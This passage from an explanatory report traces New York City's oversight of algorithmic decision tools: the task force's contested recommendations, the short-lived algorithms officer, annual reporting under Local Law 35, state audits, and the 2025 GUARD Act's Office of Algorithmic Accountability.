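City Hall replied that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus", and the mayor's office told PoliticsNY that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had agreed on the recommendations. This is consistent with the critics' complaint, because members agreed so widely partly by leaving out what divided them. According to the official report, reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing "more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity".

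Whittaker also told WNYC that the report showed "a clear bias toward the city's use of ADS" and proposed an office with very little authority. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) similarly objected that the task force assumed both that the systems were good and that the city could oversee itself. The recommendations support these criticisms. The official report's first principle is to use these systems where they promote "innovation and efficiency", and no recommendation covers when an agency should stop using one. The Organizational Structure could advise agencies but not overrule them.

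Some criticism went too far. MuckRock reported that the task force had made no specific recommendations on bias, but its recommendation to compare errors between groups is specific, even without a threshold. Cahn complained, correctly, in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure* that the recommendations filled only eight of the report's 36 pages. He also wrote that more than half of the report consisted of the task force's history, members' biographies and thanks. Those parts take up 13 pages, or 17 with the chapter on the task force's difficulties, which is still just under half.

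Cahn's more serious allegation in the same article was that the city already had "model cards", with performance data and intended uses, for dozens of systems and had kept them from the task force. He did not say how he knew, and he had stopped attending in January 2019. A city spokesman told Nextgov that Cahn had represented his former employer at only three of several dozen meetings and events, and had "completely misrepresented the facts". In the quoted reply, the spokesman did not say whether the cards existed.

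Whittaker's complaint that the report left out dissenting views, which PoliticsNY quoted from The Verge, is partly right. The official report records that some members wanted enforcement powers, a more detailed ranking scheme, and fuller reporting on why agencies used each system and how well it worked. But it does not name those members or print their proposed definitions, so the Council could not tell from it how many experts wanted stronger rules or exactly what they would have written.

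## What did the city do after the report?

De Blasio acted on one recommendation on 19 November 2019, the day the official report came out, when he signed an executive order creating the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. His successor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in January 2022. The City Council made a more lasting change in 2021, when it passed a law requiring agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. In November 2025 the Council also voted to create an oversight office that could correct how agencies use these tools. By late August 2026, City Hall had budgeted for the office but had not announced its opening.

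### The algorithms officer

Under the New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019), the officer worked in the mayor's office and reported to the director of Operations. The director was still Thamkittikasem, who had told the Council that the task force would not produce a list of the city's algorithms. The order gave the officer ten duties, most of which follow the official report closely. The officer had to:

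- write principles and policies for agencies, with criteria for identifying, ranking and assessing their tools;
- design a procedure for agencies to report which tools they used in making decisions;
- educate the public and run a website that took questions and published "certain information" about the tools;
- set up a citywide procedure for people affected by a tool to request information, and direct them to the right agency;
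- set up another procedure for receiving, investigating and addressing complaints of harm;
- keep up with research, and report on progress to the mayor and the speaker every two years from 1 December 2020.

Two committees would advise the officer. A steering committee of senior officials from the law department, the human rights commission and the city's privacy, data and technology offices would meet every quarter. A seven-member advisory committee, made up of the officer and members of the public, would meet at least twice a year, including once in public. The Council speaker could appoint three of the seven, whereas the Council had had no say in who sat on the task force.

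The order directed agencies to "fully cooperate" with the officer, which they had never been told to do with the task force. But it set no penalty for refusing and no deadline for agencies' reports, and it didn't specify what they had to include. If a tool harmed someone, the officer could investigate and advise the agency on "any further actions that may be appropriate", but could not make the agency stop using the tool.

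The order exempted information whose disclosure would break the law, compromise public safety, or interfere with a police investigation "or other investigative activity by an agency". That last phrase could cover child welfare inquiries. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz (2020) told the Council on behalf of the NYCLU that the police would probably interpret the public safety exemption "in the broadest sense". He thought police systems needed the most scrutiny because they might rely on data from unconstitutional and racially biased policing. He also objected that creating the post further delayed any release of information about the city's systems.

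Several task force members welcomed the order in the New York City Mayor's Office's press release, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (2019). Stoyanovich called it "a necessary step" towards making the recommendations "concrete and actionable". Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC and a task force member, was also pleased, but said in City & State's *Why New York City is getting an algorithms officer* that she wanted "a full office with real authority and fully resourced". Richardson told Nextgov that the mayor and the city had created the role only "to seem like they did something".

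The order fell short of what Samuels wanted. It provided for staff within 90 days without specifying how many, and it gave the officer little authority. Richardson's verdict was a little too harsh, because city agencies did begin reporting annually under the order.

### Adams abolishes the post

Mayor Adams signed *Executive Order 3* on 19 January 2022. It renamed the city's information-technology department the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and merged the cybersecurity, data analytics and privacy offices into it. It also abolished the post of algorithms officer, which had existed for 26 months, and revoked Executive Order 50.

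OTI took over the officer's general role, described in almost the same words, of guiding agencies in the "development, responsible use and assessment" of algorithmic tools and educating the public about them. But the revocation removed the specific duties, including the procedures for complaints and information requests. It also ended the requirement for an advisory committee, and with it the speaker's three appointments. OTI's head could set up oversight committees but did not have to include anyone from outside government.

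### How reporting became law

Koo had introduced a bill, Int. 1806, in November 2019 to make agencies report their automated decision systems every year. Agencies would give each system's name, what it was meant to measure, how they would use the results, who developed it and when they first used it. In BetaNYC's *Council Member Peter Koo Introduces Bill to Require Reporting*, Vacca supported the bill and hoped the administration would offer more than "a bureaucratic shuffling of the deck". Richardson urged the Council to pass it quickly. The NYCLU gave it "qualified support" as a first step.

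The Council narrowed the bill before passing it. Koo's first version, like Local Law 49, covered any computerised algorithm that made decisions or helped to make them. The amended text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, covers "algorithmic tools" instead. The bill became Local Law 35 of 2022. An OTI official called it that at a Council hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), but OTI's annual report dates the law to 2021, the year the Council passed it.

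The New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, a later bill to amend the law, reproduces its definition. A program must meet three conditions to count as an algorithmic tool:

- It comes from machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
- An agency uses it to make decisions or to help make them.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

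The law excludes basic software such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, which settled the task force's long argument largely in the officials' favour. An agency could now probably leave out even the caseworker's benefits formula that Whittaker had wanted to include.

Agencies must report by 31 December each year, and the city must send a combined report to the mayor and the speaker by 31 March. Each entry must give the tool's name, purpose and starting date, the type and source of its data, how the agency uses the results, and any vendor's role. Agencies can withhold information if releasing it would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

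The law does not require agencies to report error rates or the results of bias tests, although the task force had recommended that they report any test results. It does cover every algorithmic tool an agency has used, while the task force had asked for reports only on the highest-priority systems.

### How many tools have agencies reported?

The second annual round, for 2021, still followed the policies written under Executive Order 50, which had a similar three-part test. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* lists 44 agencies and offices, of which 11 reported 21 tools. The fire department had six, the education and police departments three each, the child welfare agency two, and seven others one each. Agencies had to report only high-priority tools, meaning those that used machine learning or other artificial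 intelligence, or that handled personally identifying information.

Some of the agencies that reported no tools are surprising. The probation department reported none, although in 2019 the Legal Aid Society had described a tool that the department used to recommend sentences for juveniles. The transport department also reported none, although it had supplied one of the four examples that the task force reviewed. These agencies may have stopped using the systems or decided that the systems did not qualify. The public record of exclusions that the coalition proposed in 2018 would have shown which explanation was correct.

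Reporting has since grown. OTI told the Council in October 2024 that it had worked with 45 agencies in the previous round and had invited 24 more offices to take part, including the Council and the offices of other elected officials, which Local Law 49 had excluded. The latest inventory, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026), covers 2025 and has "a record number of agencies disclosing a record number of algorithmic tools". The count may have risen because agencies reported tools they had left out before, rather than because they are using more.

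### What can a resident learn from an entry?

One of the child welfare agency's entries for 2021 describes its Severe Harm Predictive Model. The agency began using the model in May 2018, the month de Blasio appointed the task force.

The agency handled about 56,000 investigations a year, but its quality assurance staff could review only about 3,000. The model uses machine learning to estimate how likely each child in an open investigation is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 18 months. Each investigation gets the score of its highest-risk child, and staff review the highest-scoring investigations. If they find gaps in the work, the local office must fix them and report back. According to the agency, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

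A parent can learn from this that the agency scores every child in an active investigation, and that a high score leads to a second look at the caseworker's work. About one in 19 investigations gets this review. The agency says the model informs no decision about a family except which cases to review. The review could still affect a family indirectly, because a caseworker told to fill gaps may ask more questions.

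Parents cannot learn from the entry whether their own case was among the 3,000, how to challenge a score, which facts raise it, how often the model is wrong, or whether it selects Black families more often than white families with similar histories. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reports that the agency's tool for identifying children at higher risk uses variables correlated with socioeconomic status, such as neighbourhood and family size. A parent would need such details to judge whether the model was fair.

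The entry for the school-matching system is fuller and describes the Gale-Shapley algorithm step by step. Each student "proposes" to a first choice, and each school tentatively keeps the applicants who rank highest under its rules. Rejected students propose to the next school on their list, and a school can drop an applicant it has kept if a higher-ranked one arrives. This answers much of Vacca's old question about the child who gets a sixth-choice school. The first five schools filled their seats with applicants they ranked higher. But a family would still need the child's lottery number and priority at each school to see why those schools turned that child down.

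### The state comptroller's audit

Tom DiNapoli, the state comptroller, published an audit of the city's AI governance in February 2023. It covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies that included the police and the departments of child welfare, education and buildings. The audit, quoted by City & State New York, concluded that "NYC does not have an effective AI governance framework". Each agency had developed its own methods, and the result was "ad hoc and incomplete".

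According to Smart Cities Dive, the auditors found that agencies had to report some uses of AI, but "there were no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI". Executive Order 50 had required the algorithms officer to write such rules, and the audit covered the entire time the post existed, which suggests that the officer never completed a central part of the job.

DiNapoli recommended that the city adopt a common framework, identify the gaps in its policies and fill them. That October, OTI published an AI Action Plan with 37 actions. Two years later, the office told City & State that it had "addressed" 35 of them, but it was unclear how many the office had finished.

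### The GUARD Act

Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's Committee on Technology, wanted binding rules and called the plan "words on a page". In February 2024 she had introduced Int. 199, a bill to create an oversight office. Under the bill's first version, the office would have looked for bias in agencies' tools, assessed new tools before agencies deployed them, and investigated complaints. But it would only have been able to report its findings to the agency and make recommendations.

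OTI and the NYCLU objected to the bill at a hearing that October. Alex Foard of OTI testified that it "may unintentionally dismantle" the office's work on risk assessment and annual reporting, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). He added that the new office would take over some of the human rights commission's work. The NYCLU opposed the bill and two related ones as too weak, saying they lacked clear requirements and covered too little, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (2024).

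The Council passed amended versions of the three bills on 25 November 2025, under the name GUARD Act. The vote on Int. 199 was 48–0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The three bills appear in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195:

- Local Law 188 creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints and comments from the public, and carry out "corrective action" on the city's use of a tool.
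- Local Law 193 requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that build, buy or use AI affecting the public.
- Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

The power to take corrective action is the largest advance on Executive Order 50 and the task force's advice, under which the central body could only recommend a response. The New York City Council's (2025) summary of the package does not define "corrective action", so it is unclear whether the office could order an agency to stop using a tool. Assessing tools before deployment could catch ordinary failures as well as bias. For example, the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that a chatbot associated with MyCity, a city online platform, did not consistently give accurate or reliable information.

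Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project warned in October 2025 that the bills did not say what the standards should be or how to audit a tool. How strong the standards are will therefore depend mostly on who writes them, as was true of the guidelines that the task force left to its proposed central body.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The administration of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, had to create the new office by June. In July, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). By late August, it had announced nothing more. Mamdani had expressed some scepticism about AI, but OTI had issued no new guidance to agencies since he took office, and existing uses appeared largely to continue.

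On 27 August DiNapoli published a follow-up audit. As of April, OTI had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. It had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun developing a risk-assessment process. But agencies could treat the assessments as voluntary, and OTI had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

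DiNapoli also told City & State that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. His statement is consistent with OTI's claim of record numbers, because OTI relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some AI falls outside the reporting law's definition. In 2019, de Blasio ordered a formal process for handling public concerns about AI systems, but DiNapoli said the city had none.

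The Council has also passed narrower laws. *Local Law No. 55* (New York City Council, 2025) requires the police to have a facial recognition policy and to audit compliance with it regularly. *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed a separate complaints office in the city's consumer agency, which supporters saw as an answer to weak enforcement of the city's law on hiring algorithms, according to Hoodline (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) testified in October at a rare hearing of the full Council on more AI bills.

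| Measure | Latest known status in 2026 | Task force recommendation it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports on algorithmic tools (Local Law 35 of 2022) | In operation | Agencies report and publish information about their systems, though without test results |
| Office of Algorithmic Accountability (Local Law 188 of 2025) | Passed; six positions in the budget, no opening announced by late August | A central body, with a channel for questions from the public |
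| Minimum standards for agencies (Local Law 193 of 2025) | Passed; depends on the new office | Citywide policies |
| List of assessed AI systems (Local Law 195 of 2025) | Passed; depends on the new office | Public information, but only on systems the office has assessed |
| Police facial recognition policy and audits (Local Law 55 of 2025) | Passed | None specifically; the task force made no recommendations for individual agencies |
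| Study of effects on city employees (Local Law 25 of 2026) | Passed | None |
| AI complaints office in the consumer agency | Proposed in May | None |
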